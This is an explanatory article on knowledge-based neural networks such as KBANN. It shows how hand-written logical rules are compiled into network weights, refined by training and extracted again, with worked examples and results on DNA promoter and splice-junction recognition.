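# Compiling logical rules into neural networks and extracting rules from them

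## Rules, networks and the cycle of compiling, training and extracting

Knowledge-based neural networks start with hand-written logical rules built into their structure. A researcher first compiles the rules by translating them into a network's units, links and starting weights. Training on examples then corrects the knowledge in the network. Finally, the researcher extracts rules that describe what the trained network computes. Work on this cycle began in the late 1980s at the University of Wisconsin and spread in the 1990s to groups in Germany, Britain and Brazil. It belongs to neural-symbolic integration, a field that tries to combine explicit logic with learning from data.

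### Rules and logic programs

A rule, or Horn clause, is a statement of the form "if these conditions all hold, then this conclusion holds". The conditions are its antecedents and the conclusion is its consequent. By convention the consequent comes first, and a comma means "and". Three rules about a lamp:

    lit ← powered, switched_on
    powered ← mains
    powered ← battery

Two rules with the same consequent express an "or". For example, the lamp has power if the mains is working or if there is a battery. A rule with no antecedents is a fact.

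These three rules are a very small domain theory, which *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) defines as a collection of rules describing the inferences that one can draw from given facts in a particular task. An expert writes the rules and may get them wrong. The lamp theory, for example, overlooks that a lamp with a burnt-out bulb stays dark. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) gives a real example, with fourteen rules for recognising promoters, the sites on bacterial DNA where gene expression begins. The top rule is promoter ← contact, conformation, and the rules below it specify which DNA letters must stand at which positions. The rules come from the biological literature, and Shavlik labels them "imperfect" from the start.

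To mend the lamp theory one needs a negated condition:

    lit ← powered, switched_on, not broken

A logic program is a set of rules, possibly with negated conditions, read as a definition of what is true. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) gave the standard account of negation in these programs, in which one may conclude "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The lamp program contains no rule or fact that would prove *broken*, so the lamp counts as not broken. Similarly, the two rules for *powered* mean that the lamp has power if and only if at least one of them applies. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* shows why this reading is convenient. Someone describing the wiring of a house lists only the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that are broken, and everything else takes its default value.

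The drawback of this convenience is that new facts can invalidate old conclusions. We can conclude from *mains* and *switched_on* that the lamp is lit, but not if we add the fact *broken*. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. Circular negation causes worse problems. The rules a ← not b and b ← not a together imply only that a and b have different truth values, and a ← not a contradicts itself. Such ambiguity and contradiction cannot occur in an acyclic program, which gives every statement exactly one truth value. A program is acyclic if its statements can be numbered so that every condition of a rule has a lower number than its conclusion. The lamp program is acyclic because we can number *mains*, *battery*, *switched_on* and *broken* 1, *powered* 2 and *lit* 3.

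All of this is propositional logic, which treats whole statements as units. *Powered* has no inner parts, and a house with forty lamps would need forty copies of the program. First-order logic also has objects, relations and variables, so that one rule covers every lamp X and every circuit C:

    lit(X) ← on_circuit(X, C), live(C), switched_on(X), not broken(X)

A rule about finitely many objects, such as those in a house, can be replaced by its instances, which are propositional rules. With infinitely many objects, the list of instances would never end. *Connectionist Model Generation* (Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler, 2007) gives three rules as an example: zero is even, the successor of an odd number is even, and a number is odd if it is not even. These rules determine the truth of infinitely many statements, but a network has a fixed, finite number of units. Most early work therefore stayed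 with propositional rules.

### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links, each link carrying a number, its weight. A unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the link between them and adds up the products. The sum is its net input. It then compares the net input with a number of its own, the bias. In the networks of Towell and Shavlik the comparison goes through the logistic function:

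    activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(net input − bias))

The activation is close to 1 when the net input is well above the bias and close to 0 when it is well below. Input units hold the description of an example, output units hold the answer, and any units in between are hidden units.

An older and cruder unit has a hard threshold. It outputs 1 if its net input exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. One such unit is enough for each of the basic logical operations, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false:

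| Operation | Weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| A or B | 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| not A | −1 | −0.5 |
| powered, switched_on, not broken | 1, 1, −1 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the sum reaches 2 only when the lamp has power, the switch is on and the bulb is intact. Every other combination gives 1 or less, and the unit stays off. Rules can be compiled into networks because a single unit can compute a rule like this one.

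The idea of compiling rules into networks goes back at least to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). McCulloch and Pitts observed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, so its firing can be treated as a proposition. They drew small nets for "or", "and" and "this and not that", and proved that such nets can be combined into a net for any expression made from these operations. Their worked example is a real illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it stays longer. They wrote this as two rules. The "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired three time steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then turned the rules into a net, working from the innermost brackets outwards.

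Their cells differ from the units in the table in two ways. First, a single active inhibitory connection prevents a cell from firing, whereas a negative weight only lowers the sum. McCulloch and Pitts proved that this difference affects the layout and timing of nets but not which expressions they can compute. Second, their nets cannot compute "not" on its own, because a cell needs some excitation to fire. Any expression they can compute must therefore be false when all its parts are false. A negative threshold, or an extra input that is always on, removes this restriction.

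A single unit cannot represent every rule. Suppose the lamp hangs over a staircase with a switch at each end and lights when exactly one of them is up. Call the two weights u and v and the threshold t. The lamp is dark with both switches down, so t is at least 0. It lights with either switch alone, so u and v both exceed t, and their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t. The unit therefore also fires with both switches up, when the lamp should be dark. The solution is to write two rules, "first up and second not" and "second up and first not", give each a hidden unit, and let an output unit compute the "or". Bader and colleagues illustrate their own propositional translation with a program of exactly this form.

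McCulloch and Pitts assumed, for their basic calculus, that the structure of the net does not change with time. Later work added learning. Towell and Shavlik credit McCulloch and Pitts, and the logician Stephen Kleene, with translating rules into nets, and claim as their own contribution only the idea of training the nets afterwards.

The logistic function matters because of training. The output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. The output of a logistic unit changes with every small change in a weight, so training can adjust the unit, and it can still follow the rule. Multiplying the lamp unit's weights and bias by 4 gives weights of 4, 4 and −4 and a bias of 6. Its logistic activation is then about 0.88 when the rule applies and at most about 0.12 when it does not.

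The standard way to adjust the weights is backpropagation. The algorithm runs an example through the network and measures the error, which is the gap between the output and the correct answer. It then works backwards from the output to calculate how a slight change in each weight would change the error, and moves each weight a small step to reduce it. It repeats this for every example, usually going through the whole set many times. Suppose the examples include lamps that stay dark in damp rooms, a condition the expert forgot. If the network has a link from an input *damp* to the lamp unit, with a starting weight of zero, these examples push that weight below zero. They also lower the weights from *powered* and *switched_on*, but the examples of lamps in dry rooms raise those two again. The network ends up with something close to a new condition, "not damp".

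### Why combine them

By the 1980s, expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to a specialist task, had shown that rules could be worth a lot of money. The lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* describe a well-known example that turned customers' requirements into complete specifications for VAX computers. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and it saved DEC, the manufacturer, an estimated $25 million a year. It also needed expensive rewriting to keep working.

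Towell and Shavlik list the reasons why such upkeep is hard. Hand-built systems usually assume that their rules are complete and correct, but such rules are nearly impossible to write for most real tasks. Attempting completeness may take thousands of interacting rules, which may be intolerably slow to use. As the interactions multiply, it becomes difficult to predict everything that editing a single rule will change. Getting the rules from experts was also difficult. d'Avila Garcez, Zaverucha and da Silva, in *Applying the Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming System*, call this problem by its common name, the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

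Learning from examples avoids the bottleneck but has its own difficulties. A learner with no knowledge of the task depends on whoever chose the features, and Towell and Shavlik remark that some choices can make a computer and a cookie look very similar. Rare exceptions may hardly appear in the data. With neural networks, the result can also depend heavily on the starting weights, there is no general method for choosing how many units to use and how to connect them, and the trained network is very hard to interpret. Still, according to Shavlik, a series of comparisons that began in 1989 found networks at least as accurate as decision trees, a standard symbolic method, even on tasks that seemed to call for symbols, although the detailed results were inconsistent.

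The argument for combining rules and networks is that their weaknesses are largely complementary. Rules can supply the layout and starting weights that a network lacks, and training on examples can make the corrections that the rules need. The trained network must then be converted back into a form that people can read.

### The three steps

Compiling turns every supporting fact into an input unit, every intermediate conclusion into a hidden unit and every final conclusion into an output unit, with heavily weighted links from the antecedents. In the lamp network, *mains*, *battery*, *switched_on* and *broken* are inputs, *powered* is a hidden unit and *lit* is the output. This step is meant to give training a good starting point, because the network already gives the same answers as the rules and has units for useful intermediate ideas. Shavlik reports that in four domains, compiled networks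 made significantly fewer errors than networks with random starting weights when there were few training examples, and that the gap closed when there was enough data. On this view, a domain theory is "worth" a certain number of examples, so its benefit is real but limited, and largest where data are scarce or costly.

Refining is meant to repair the rules without anyone having to find the faulty one. Backpropagation can weaken an irrelevant condition. It can also add a condition the expert left out, by strengthening links whose weights start at or near zero. Adding a whole missing rule is harder, because the network may have too few units to represent it.

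Extraction is meant to recover the improved rules from the trained network. Shavlik gives several reasons for wanting them: to understand what the network has learned, to uncover a scientific discovery that its weights may contain, to explain its later decisions, and to pass the knowledge to another program, such as a planner. This step does not depend on the other two, since one can also try to extract rules from a network that had none compiled into it.

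In Geoffrey Towell's doctoral work, compiled networks refined domain theories better than purely symbolic systems did, even when the comparison used the rules extracted from the networks. Symbolic systems such as EITHER, which Towell and Shavlik use for comparison, correct the rules directly, so the corrected theory can be read as soon as learning ends. If correcting rules directly worked as well, there would be little reason to go through a network. Shavlik's explanation for the result is that searching a continuous space of weights works better on real problems than searching through combinations of discrete rules. He concedes that the results may be specific to the problems tested, and he lists the question as open.

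Shavlik also saw a second weakness, which is that backpropagation does not ensure that a hidden unit keeps its original meaning. After training, the unit labelled *powered* may respond to a mixture of power, damp and the position of the switch, and an extracted rule that still uses the word *powered* would then mislead its reader. There was also no good measure of how comprehensible a set of rules is, which made it hard to compare extraction methods.

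### The main groups

At Wisconsin, Jude Shavlik and Towell published a first version of the method in 1989 and KBANN, short for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, in 1990. The Dresden work began with a 1994 paper by Steffen Hölldobler and Yvonne Kalinke, who proved that a three-layer network can carry out one inference step of any propositional logic program. *Logic Programs and Connectionist Networks*, by Hitzler, Hölldobler and Seda, extended this to first-order programs, which networks can approximate, and in 2007 Bader and colleagues reported experiments with a trainable first-order system. From 1996 on, Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha, working in London and Rio de Janeiro, combined the Wisconsin training method with the Dresden construction in a system called CILP. Its main publication is *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and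 Zaverucha, 1999). Their cycle adds two steps, in which the trained network performs deductions and an expert checks the extracted program before it goes back in as new background knowledge. *Relational Learning by Using Bottom Clauses into C-IL2P* (França, 2012), from the Rio group, later adapted the system to learning about relations between objects.

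## How KBANN turns a rule set into a network

KBANN translates a domain theory in seven steps. The first two build a network that mirrors the rules, and the other five prepare it for training, mainly by adding units and links that are not in the rules. Researchers still refer to the method after more than thirty years. For example, *CPUNeSy* (2026), a paper on reliable neuro-symbolic reasoning, credits KBANN and CILP with establishing ways to encode symbolic rules in neural networks.

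### The unit for a single rule

KBANN creates a unit for a rule's consequent and links each antecedent to that unit. The link has weight ω if the antecedent is positive and −ω if it is negated. For a rule with P positive antecedents, the bias is (P − ½)ω. Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4, which they found by trial to work well.

The rule A ← B, C, D, not E has three positive antecedents, so the weights are 4, 4, 4 and −4 and the bias is 2.5 × 4 = 10. If B, C and D are true and E is false, the net input is 12. That exceeds the bias by 2, so the logistic function gives 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. If one condition fails, the net input drops to 8, because a false B, C or D removes 4 from the sum and a true E subtracts 4. The net input is then 2 below the bias, and the output is about 0.12. Each further failure lowers the net input by another 4, and with two failures the output is about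 0.002. Only one of the sixteen possible input combinations, the one that satisfies the rule, gives an output above 0.5.

The ½ in the formula puts the bias midway between Pω, the rule's net input when all its conditions hold, and (P − 1)ω, its net input when exactly one fails. The margin is therefore ω/2 on both sides, however long the rule is.

An "or" of single conditions, such as A ← B, A ← C, A ← D and A ← E, also uses weights of ω, but its bias is always ω/2. With ω = 4, one true condition gives a net input of 4 against a bias of 2, and the unit outputs 0.88. With none true, it outputs 0.12.

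Biases between these two settings give M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of their N conditions are true. For example, the rule "at least two of B, C, D and E" needs a bias of 1.5ω. One of the DNA rules that Towell and Shavlik used requires a C or a T in at least six of ten positions. KBANN encodes this rule in one unit, whereas ordinary rules would have to list all 210 ways of choosing six positions from ten.

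### Why two rules for one conclusion need separate units

Suppose Y follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3 together, and also from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7 together. The simplest design, linking all seven conditions to the unit for Y with weight ω, would let wrong combinations turn the unit on. The bias must be below 3ω for the shorter rule to work, but then any three of the seven conditions turn the unit on. Only one of the 35 possible sets of three satisfies a rule. Towell and Shavlik give 1, 3, 4 and 7 as an example of an unwanted combination.

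Choosing different weights for the seven links does not help. If the bias is θ, the weights of conditions 1, 2 and 3 must add up to more than θ, and so must the weights of 4, 5, 6 and 7, so all seven add up to more than 2θ. If the conditions are instead split into 1, 3, 4, 7 and 2, 5, 6, the weights of at least one group must therefore add up to more than θ. That group turns the unit on, although it does not contain a complete rule.

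KBANN therefore gives each of the two rules its own unit, and the unit for Y computes the "or". If a rule has only one antecedent, the unit for that antecedent can link directly to the unit for Y.

### The seven steps

Towell and Shavlik illustrate the whole procedure with a small rule set:

    Y ← S, T
    Z ← not X, Y
    B ← E, F, G
    B ← C, D
    A ← B, Z

Step 1 is the rewriting just described. B has two rules with more than one antecedent each, so KBANN invents two new terms, B′ and B″, and replaces the rules for B with four others:

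    B ← B′
    B ← B″
    B′ ← C, D
    B″ ← E, F, G

In step 2, KBANN maps the rewritten rules to a network. The eight letters that are not the conclusion of any rule (C, D, E, F, G, S, T and X) become input units, A becomes the output unit, and B, B′, B″, Y and Z become hidden units. Thirteen links come from the rules. With ω = 4, the biases are 6 for A, B′ and Y, 10 for B″, and 2 for B and Z.

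In step 3, KBANN numbers each unit by its level, which is the length of the longest path from the unit down to an input. B′, B″ and Y are at level 1, B and Z at level 2, and A at level 3. Z is at level 2 even though the input X feeds it directly, because the path through Y is longer. The levels matter only because the next steps use them.

In step 4, which is optional, the user adds hidden units, specifying how many and at which levels. The network can use these units to learn an intermediate concept that the expert suspects but has not written down. Towell and Shavlik add one at level 1 in their example, though they think the rules alone often provide enough vocabulary.

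In step 5, KBANN adds input units for features that no rule mentions but that an expert believes are relevant. In the lamp theory, *damp* would be one of these features. Without it as an input, the network could not learn that lamps fail in damp rooms.

In step 6, KBANN links every unit to every unit one level above it, giving each new link a weight of zero. If the expert has added no inputs, the example gains 30 links, more than twice as many as the rules supplied. Training can turn a new link into a new condition, as with *damp*, but only between neighbouring levels. G could become a condition of the rule for B′ but not a direct condition of Z, which is two levels above the inputs. G could influence Z only through a unit at level 1. Towell and Shavlik tried several other ways of adding links and found this one slightly better.

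Step 7 adds a small random number to every weight and bias. The numbers are too small to change any answer, but without them two extra hidden units at the same level would start out identical. Backpropagation would then make the same changes to both, so they would stay identical.

An expert who is certain of a rule can mark it as "definitional". KBANN then adds no extra links to the rule's unit and keeps its existing weights fixed during training.

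KBANN gives a feature with named values one input unit per value, so a colour that may be red, blue or green takes three units, and a position in a DNA sequence takes four. If the values have an order, KBANN also partly activates the units for nearby values. For an object of medium size, it sets *medium* to 1, *small* and *large* to ½, and *tiny* and *huge* to ¼. A true-or-false feature needs only one unit, which KBANN sets to 0.5 when the value is unknown. In the rule A ← B, C, D, not E, if B is unknown, C and D are true, and E is false, the net input is exactly 10, equal to the bias. The unit for A then outputs 0.5, which is sensible because the rule may or may not hold.

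### Where the translation breaks

Towell and Shavlik say that after step 2 the network responds "in exactly the same manner" as the rules. They support this with an intuitive argument and leave the full proofs to Towell's doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* (1991). The argument assumes that true antecedents have activations near 1 and false ones near 0. With ordinary true-or-false inputs, this holds exactly at level 1. But units at higher levels receive the outputs of other units, and with ω = 4 those outputs are 0.88 for a rule that holds and 0.12 for a rule that misses by one condition.

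The small example already shows this effect. Let C, D, S and T be true and all other inputs false, so that A follows from the rules. B′ and Y each output 0.88. B and Z each receive 4 × 0.88 = 3.52 against a bias of 2, and output 0.82. A then receives 4 × (0.82 + 0.82) = 6.57 against a bias of 6, and outputs 0.64. The answer is still right, but the margin is much smaller. If a further rule required two conclusions with outputs of 0.64, its unit would output only 0.29, which counts as false even though the conclusion follows from the rules.

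Long rules cause the same failure sooner. Consider a rule at level 2 with five conditions, each the conclusion of a level 1 rule that holds. Its net input is 4 × 5 × 0.881 = 17.62 and its bias is 4.5 × 4 = 18, so the unit falls short by 0.38 and outputs 0.41 even though every condition is true. Each condition's activation is 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 below 1, and the unit's output drops below one half when these shortfalls add up to more than ½. A rule with four conditions still works, with an output of 0.52.

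An "or" unit can fail in the opposite way. If five alternatives are false but each misses by only one condition, each outputs 0.12, and together they give the unit a net input of 2.38 against a bias of 2. The unit then outputs 0.59, so the conclusion counts as true even though none of its rules holds. This takes five near misses at once, because an alternative that fails on two conditions contributes almost nothing. The promoter theory stays just inside both limits because no conclusion in it has more than four rules and no rule combines more than two derived conclusions.

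Depth alone wears the signal down, even if each rule has only one condition. Along a chain of such rules, a true input produces 0.88, 0.82, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 and so on towards 0.5, while a false input produces values that climb towards 0.5 from below. Each unit in the chain turns an activation x into

    f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−ω(x − ½))

and the slope of this curve at x = ½ is ω/4. If ω is greater than 4, the slope there exceeds 1, and the chain has two stable values, a high one for true and a low one for false. With ω = 6, for example, a true signal settles at about 0.93. If ω is 4 or less, the only resting point is ½. KBANN's usual setting therefore lies exactly on the boundary, and a long enough chain would lose the distinction between true and false.

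Larger weights fix all of these problems, but they can weaken the error signal during backpropagation. The signal that passes down through a link to a hidden unit with activation a is multiplied by ω × a(1 − a). The term a(1 − a) is the slope of the logistic function, which approaches zero as larger weights push a toward 0 or 1. The table shows this trade-off for several values of ω. The first three columns of results concern level 1 rules that hold and a level 2 rule that depends on them. The last gives the fraction of the error signal that gets through a hidden unit whose rule holds.

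| ω | Output of a level 1 rule | Output of a level 2 rule with five conditions | Most conditions a level 2 rule can have | Error signal passed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 10 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 27 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 74 | 0.07 |

Over three hidden layers, about 7 percent of the signal remains with ω = 4, but only about 0.3 percent with ω = 8. Much less remains for units whose rules are far from holding, because their activations are closer to the flat end of the curve. A larger ω also means that training must change a weight more to remove a useless condition. A network with very large weights would copy the rules almost perfectly but hardly learn from examples, so it would do little to correct an imperfect theory. CILP, a later system by Garcez and Zaverucha, instead calculates a sufficient weight from the number of conditions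 and rules.

How much the failures matter depends on the theory. Training can correct a unit that starts at 0.41 when it should be near 1, and such a unit learns quickly because it is on the steep part of the curve. But training then has to use the examples to correct the translation as well as the theory, which is wasteful in a domain with few examples.

### Confident answers and cross-entropy

A standard network with small random weights typically starts with outputs near one half. A compiled network starts with outputs near 0 or 1, whether or not they are correct, and this causes trouble with the usual measure of error. Let d be the correct answer and a the output. The two measures that Towell and Shavlik compare are, for one output unit:

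    squared error  =  ½ (d − a)²
    cross-entropy  =  −[ d log a + (1 − d) log(1 − a) ]

The correction that reaches the output unit's net input is the slope of the error with respect to the unit's output, a, multiplied by the slope of the logistic function. For squared error, this is (d − a) × a(1 − a), where d is the correct output. The correction is therefore very small when the output is almost completely wrong. Suppose the correct output is 1 but the unit outputs 0.0025 because two conditions of a faulty rule are missing. The correction is only about 0.0025, while an undecided output of 0.5 would receive a correction of 0.125, about fifty times as large.

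With cross-entropy, the slope of the error contains a(1 − a) in its denominator, which cancels the slope of the logistic function. The correction is then d − a, or 0.9975 in this example, about 400 times larger than before. Towell and Shavlik take logarithms to base 2, which multiplies every correction by the same constant. The measure, which they took from Geoffrey Hinton, treats the output as the probability that the answer is "yes" and penalises confident errors heavily.

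David Rumelhart and his colleagues, who popularised backpropagation, thought it desirable for confident units to resist correction, because a few mislabelled examples then do little damage. This makes sense if the confidence comes from earlier training on data. In a compiled network it comes from ω, so a unit built from an untested rule is as confident as one built from a sound rule. Towell and Shavlik report that in their experience cross-entropy improved both training time and accuracy on new examples.

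Cross-entropy removes the flat slope at the output but not in the hidden units, so the losses in the last column of the table remain. Shavlik mentions the "folk wisdom" that backpropagation works poorly in networks with many hidden layers because the error signal becomes too diffuse. He adds that compiled networks are especially prone to this because the length of the rule chains determines their depth. Towell and Shavlik also tried penalizing weights that moved away from their initial values, mainly to keep the trained network readable.

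### Fu's rule-based network

*Integration of neural heuristics into knowledge-based inference* (Fu, 1989) also maps a rule base into a network, with a node for each concept and a link for each relation between concepts, and uses backpropagation to adjust the link strengths. Its rules can carry certainty factors, which are numbers for how strongly a condition supports a conclusion. KBANN has no equivalent and treats every condition of a rule as equally important.

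The main technical difference is in how the two systems compute "or". According to Towell and Shavlik, Fu used activation functions for it that are not differentiable everywhere. Such functions can avoid the problem of accumulating near misses. For example, a unit that outputs its largest input gives 0.12 for five inputs of 0.12, where KBANN's gives 0.59. But backpropagation needs derivatives, so Fu had to put the two types of unit in different layers and train them by different procedures. Fu's system did well in a study of medical diagnosis. Towell and Shavlik object that it depends on a special training method and cannot benefit from general improvements in training, whereas a KBANN network is an ordinary network that any supervised method can train.

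### Which theories KBANN cannot express

KBANN accepts only propositional rules, which contain no variables. It cannot translate lit(X) ← on_circuit(X, C), live(C), because each unit stands for one fixed statement and the network cannot record which lamp X refers to. Towell and Shavlik thought this was unlikely to change soon, because no suitable technique existed for binding variables in a network. They noted that inductive logic programming, which learns rules with variables directly in logical form, did not have this restriction.

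The rules must also be acyclic. If a depends on b and b on a, there is no longest path to an input, so step 3 cannot assign levels. Towell and Shavlik regarded this restriction as a convenience, not a fundamental limit. Algorithms for training networks with cycles already existed, and Richard Maclin and Shavlik had extended KBANN to finite-state grammars, in which the network's current state feeds into its next one.

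If every rule leads straight from inputs to a final conclusion, and no conclusion has more than one rule, the compiled network has no hidden units. Unless the user adds some in step 4, each output can learn only what a single unit can compute, so the network cannot learn how the lamp with two staircase switches behaves.

A rule the expert left out entirely is the hardest case. In *Connectionist Theory Refinement*, Opitz and Shavlik took a small theory with two rules for a conclusion b and supposed that a third rule, b ← not d, e, g, was also true. They compiled the two known rules and trained the network on every possible example of the full concept. The network still could not completely learn when the theory's final conclusion held, because it had no unit for the third rule. Training can only make an existing unit represent two rules at once, and the case of the seven conditions shows why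 one unit often cannot. An expert can add a spare unit in step 4, but must guess in advance where a rule is missing.

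## What KBANN achieved on DNA sequences

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems from molecular biology. Michiel Noordewier, who worked with them, took the rules for both from the biological literature. In each problem, the input is a short piece of DNA, written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and the network has to recognise a particular kind of site.

### The two tasks

A promoter is the stretch of DNA in front of a gene where the enzyme RNA polymerase binds and begins to copy the gene. The promoter dataset has 53 promoters from the bacterium *E. coli* and 53 other sequences, all 57 letters long. Biologists number the letters from the point where copying starts, so the sequences run from position −50 to +7. According to the rules, the polymerase must touch the DNA in two regions, about 35 and about 10 letters before the gene, and the DNA must also have a suitable shape,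 or conformation. Each of these three requirements has four alternative rules. For example, one rule for the first region requires the letters TTGACA starting at position −36.

These rules are so strict that none of the 106 sequences satisfies them. Unmodified, they classify every sequence as negative, which is correct for exactly half of them.

The other task concerns splice junctions. In organisms whose cells have a nucleus, the cell copies a gene, then cuts some stretches (introns) out of the copy and keeps the rest (exons). The network must decide whether the midpoint of a 60-letter sequence is a donor (where an exon ends and an intron begins), an acceptor (where an intron ends and an exon begins) or neither. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences*, took their examples from all the primate genes with complete entries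 in the GenBank database. They drew the negative examples from the same genes, which they considered more realistic than random strings of letters. This gave 3,190 sequences, about a quarter of them donors, a quarter acceptors and half neither. Most of the tests used only 1,000 of these, to save computing time.

The 23 splice-junction rules classify 61 percent of the examples correctly, but they too are right mainly on examples that are neither acceptors nor donors. They recognise 40 percent of the acceptors and only 3 percent of the donors. Always answering "neither" would be right about half the time.

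### Comparison with data-only learners and biologists' methods

Towell and Shavlik compared KBANN with six systems that learn from examples alone:

- a standard network with one hidden layer, trained by backpropagation
- the Perceptron, which has no hidden units
- ID3, which builds decision trees
- Cobweb, which sorts examples into a hierarchy of clusters
- nearest neighbour, which classifies a sequence by the most similar training examples
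- PEBLS, a nearest-neighbour method that learns how similar two letters are

For promoters, they added two methods from biologists. Gary Stormo's method counts how often each letter occurs at each position and uses those counts to score new sequences. Michael O'Neill's method is a set of hand-written filters and involves no learning.

In the promoter test, Towell and Shavlik left out one sequence at a time, trained on the other 105 and tested on the one left out. Because the order of the examples and the random starting weights can affect the result, they repeated this with eleven orderings and ten sets of weights, which meant training 11,660 networks for KBANN alone. Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier (1990), in *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)*, list the error counts from an earlier round of leave-one-out tests: 4 of 106 for KBANN, 8 for the standard network, 12 for O'Neill's filters,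 13 for nearest neighbour and 19 for ID3. In the 1994 comparison KBANN again came first, with a statistically significant lead over all six learners.

There are several reasons to treat this ranking with caution. The gap between KBANN and the standard network in the earlier round was only four sequences. In the 1994 comparison, a promoter sequence counted as an error only if the system misclassified it in most of the eleven orderings. This rule lowered most error counts by one or two, but it more than halved Cobweb's. Scott Cost and Steven Salzberg, who developed PEBLS, reported that it made just four errors on the same data without using any rules, which would match KBANN's earlier result. Towell and Shavlik could not reproduce that figure with their own version of PEBLS, and they had also written their own versions of most of the other competing systems.

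Norton (1994), in *Learning to Recognize Promoter Sequences in E. Coli*, called the standard promoter task "critically flawed". The promoters came from a collection that its compilers had already adjusted to fit the consensus sequence, biologists' rough picture of a typical promoter. A system that does well on them may have learned the consensus sequence rather than what makes a sequence a promoter. If Norton is right, the data favour any system that starts from rules about typical promoters.

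KBANN also did well on a larger *E. coli* set, which the University of Wisconsin distributes with an expanded set of rules. The set has 234 promoters and 4,921 other sequences, and KBANN classified 97.7 percent of them correctly. Labeling every sequence a non-promoter would score 95.5 percent, so KBANN made about half as many errors. With only three negatives per promoter, KBANN scored 93.7 percent, compared with 75 percent for labeling everything a non-promoter. Later Wisconsin systems that could also add hidden units did one or two points better.

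KBANN's lead was much smaller on splice junctions. The table gives the percentage of errors in each class, as reported by the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)*. The last column is their weighted average, with half the weight on "neither" and a quarter on each of the other two classes.

| System | Neither | Donors | Acceptors | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
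| KBANN | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Standard network | 5.3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| PEBLS | 6.9 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Perceptron | 4.0 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| ID3 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| Cobweb | 11.8 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.1 | 11.7 | 9.1 | 20.7 |

KBANN leads in the combined figure by half a point but is not the best system in any single class. Its lead depends on how one counts errors. When Towell and Shavlik took a simple average over all runs, KBANN trained on 900 examples was 1.2 points worse than the standard network.

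### Comparison with other systems that start from rules

EITHER and Labyrinth-k revise the rules directly. EITHER uses ID3 to make small corrections. Labyrinth-k first builds the kind of hierarchy that Cobweb might have learned from examples, then continues with Cobweb's method. Towell and Shavlik compared both systems with KBANN on promoters, using up to 80 sequences for training and 26 for testing. KBANN's error rate was consistently at least 5 percentage points lower than either competitor's. With 26 test sequences, one misclassification changes the error rate by almost 4 points, although the results are averages over repeated splits. EITHER could not be compared on splice junctions because it could not handle negated conditions.

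FOCL, an inductive logic programming system, could not use the promoter rules at first because they classify every example the same way. After a slight modification, it reached an error rate of 14.2 percent with 80 training examples, according to a result by William Cohen that Towell and Shavlik quote. KBANN's error rate with the same number of examples was 7.5 percent.

Part of KBANN's advantage comes from backpropagation, which on its own made fewer errors on these data than ID3 or Cobweb. To separate this effect from how well each system used the rules, Towell and Shavlik calculated what share of its underlying learner's errors each system removed. KBANN removed the largest share, so it apparently also made better use of the rules. However, this measure favours systems with a strong underlying learner. Reducing an error rate from 10 to 5 percent counts as a 50 percent improvement, while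 reducing it from 25 to 20 percent counts as only 20 percent.

### The effect of the number of examples

On small training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points below that of a standard network in both tasks, and the gap shrank steadily as the training set grew. KBANN was still about 4 points better with the full promoter training set, but about 2 points worse with the full splice-junction set. Noordewier and colleagues had found the same reversal earlier. In their experiments, KBANN made fewer than half as many errors as the standard network with 100 examples or fewer, but its final error rate was 6.4 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for the standard network.

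KBANN also needed fewer training examples to approach its final accuracy. On promoters, it needed about 15 examples to come within five points of the error rate it reached with 80, while the standard network needed more than 50 to approach its own final error rate. On splice junctions, KBANN needed roughly a third as many examples as the standard network.

Towell and Shavlik suggest two reasons for the reversal on splice junctions. First, the theory contains few intermediate conclusions, so the network can learn little more than a Perceptron can. In the version that Noordewier and colleagues built, 31 of the 43 hidden units had fixed weights, and four of the twelve trainable ones were extra units that did not come from any rule. Second, the rules may keep the network close to the solution they encode, even when there is enough data to find a better one. Towell and Shavlik could not test the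 first explanation because they had no richer splice-junction theory. The learning curves fit the second, since the standard network overtook KBANN only when examples were plentiful.

### Structure and starting weights

Towell and Shavlik used the promoter data to test whether KBANN's advantage comes from the layout of the compiled network or from its starting weights.

To test whether the layout alone helped, they copied each compiled network and replaced all its weights and biases with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The copies had the same units and links as the originals but none of the knowledge in the weights. They took longer to train than the originals and made more errors on new sequences. The layout alone gave no benefit, since the copies were slightly less accurate than standard networks, although that difference was not statistically significant.

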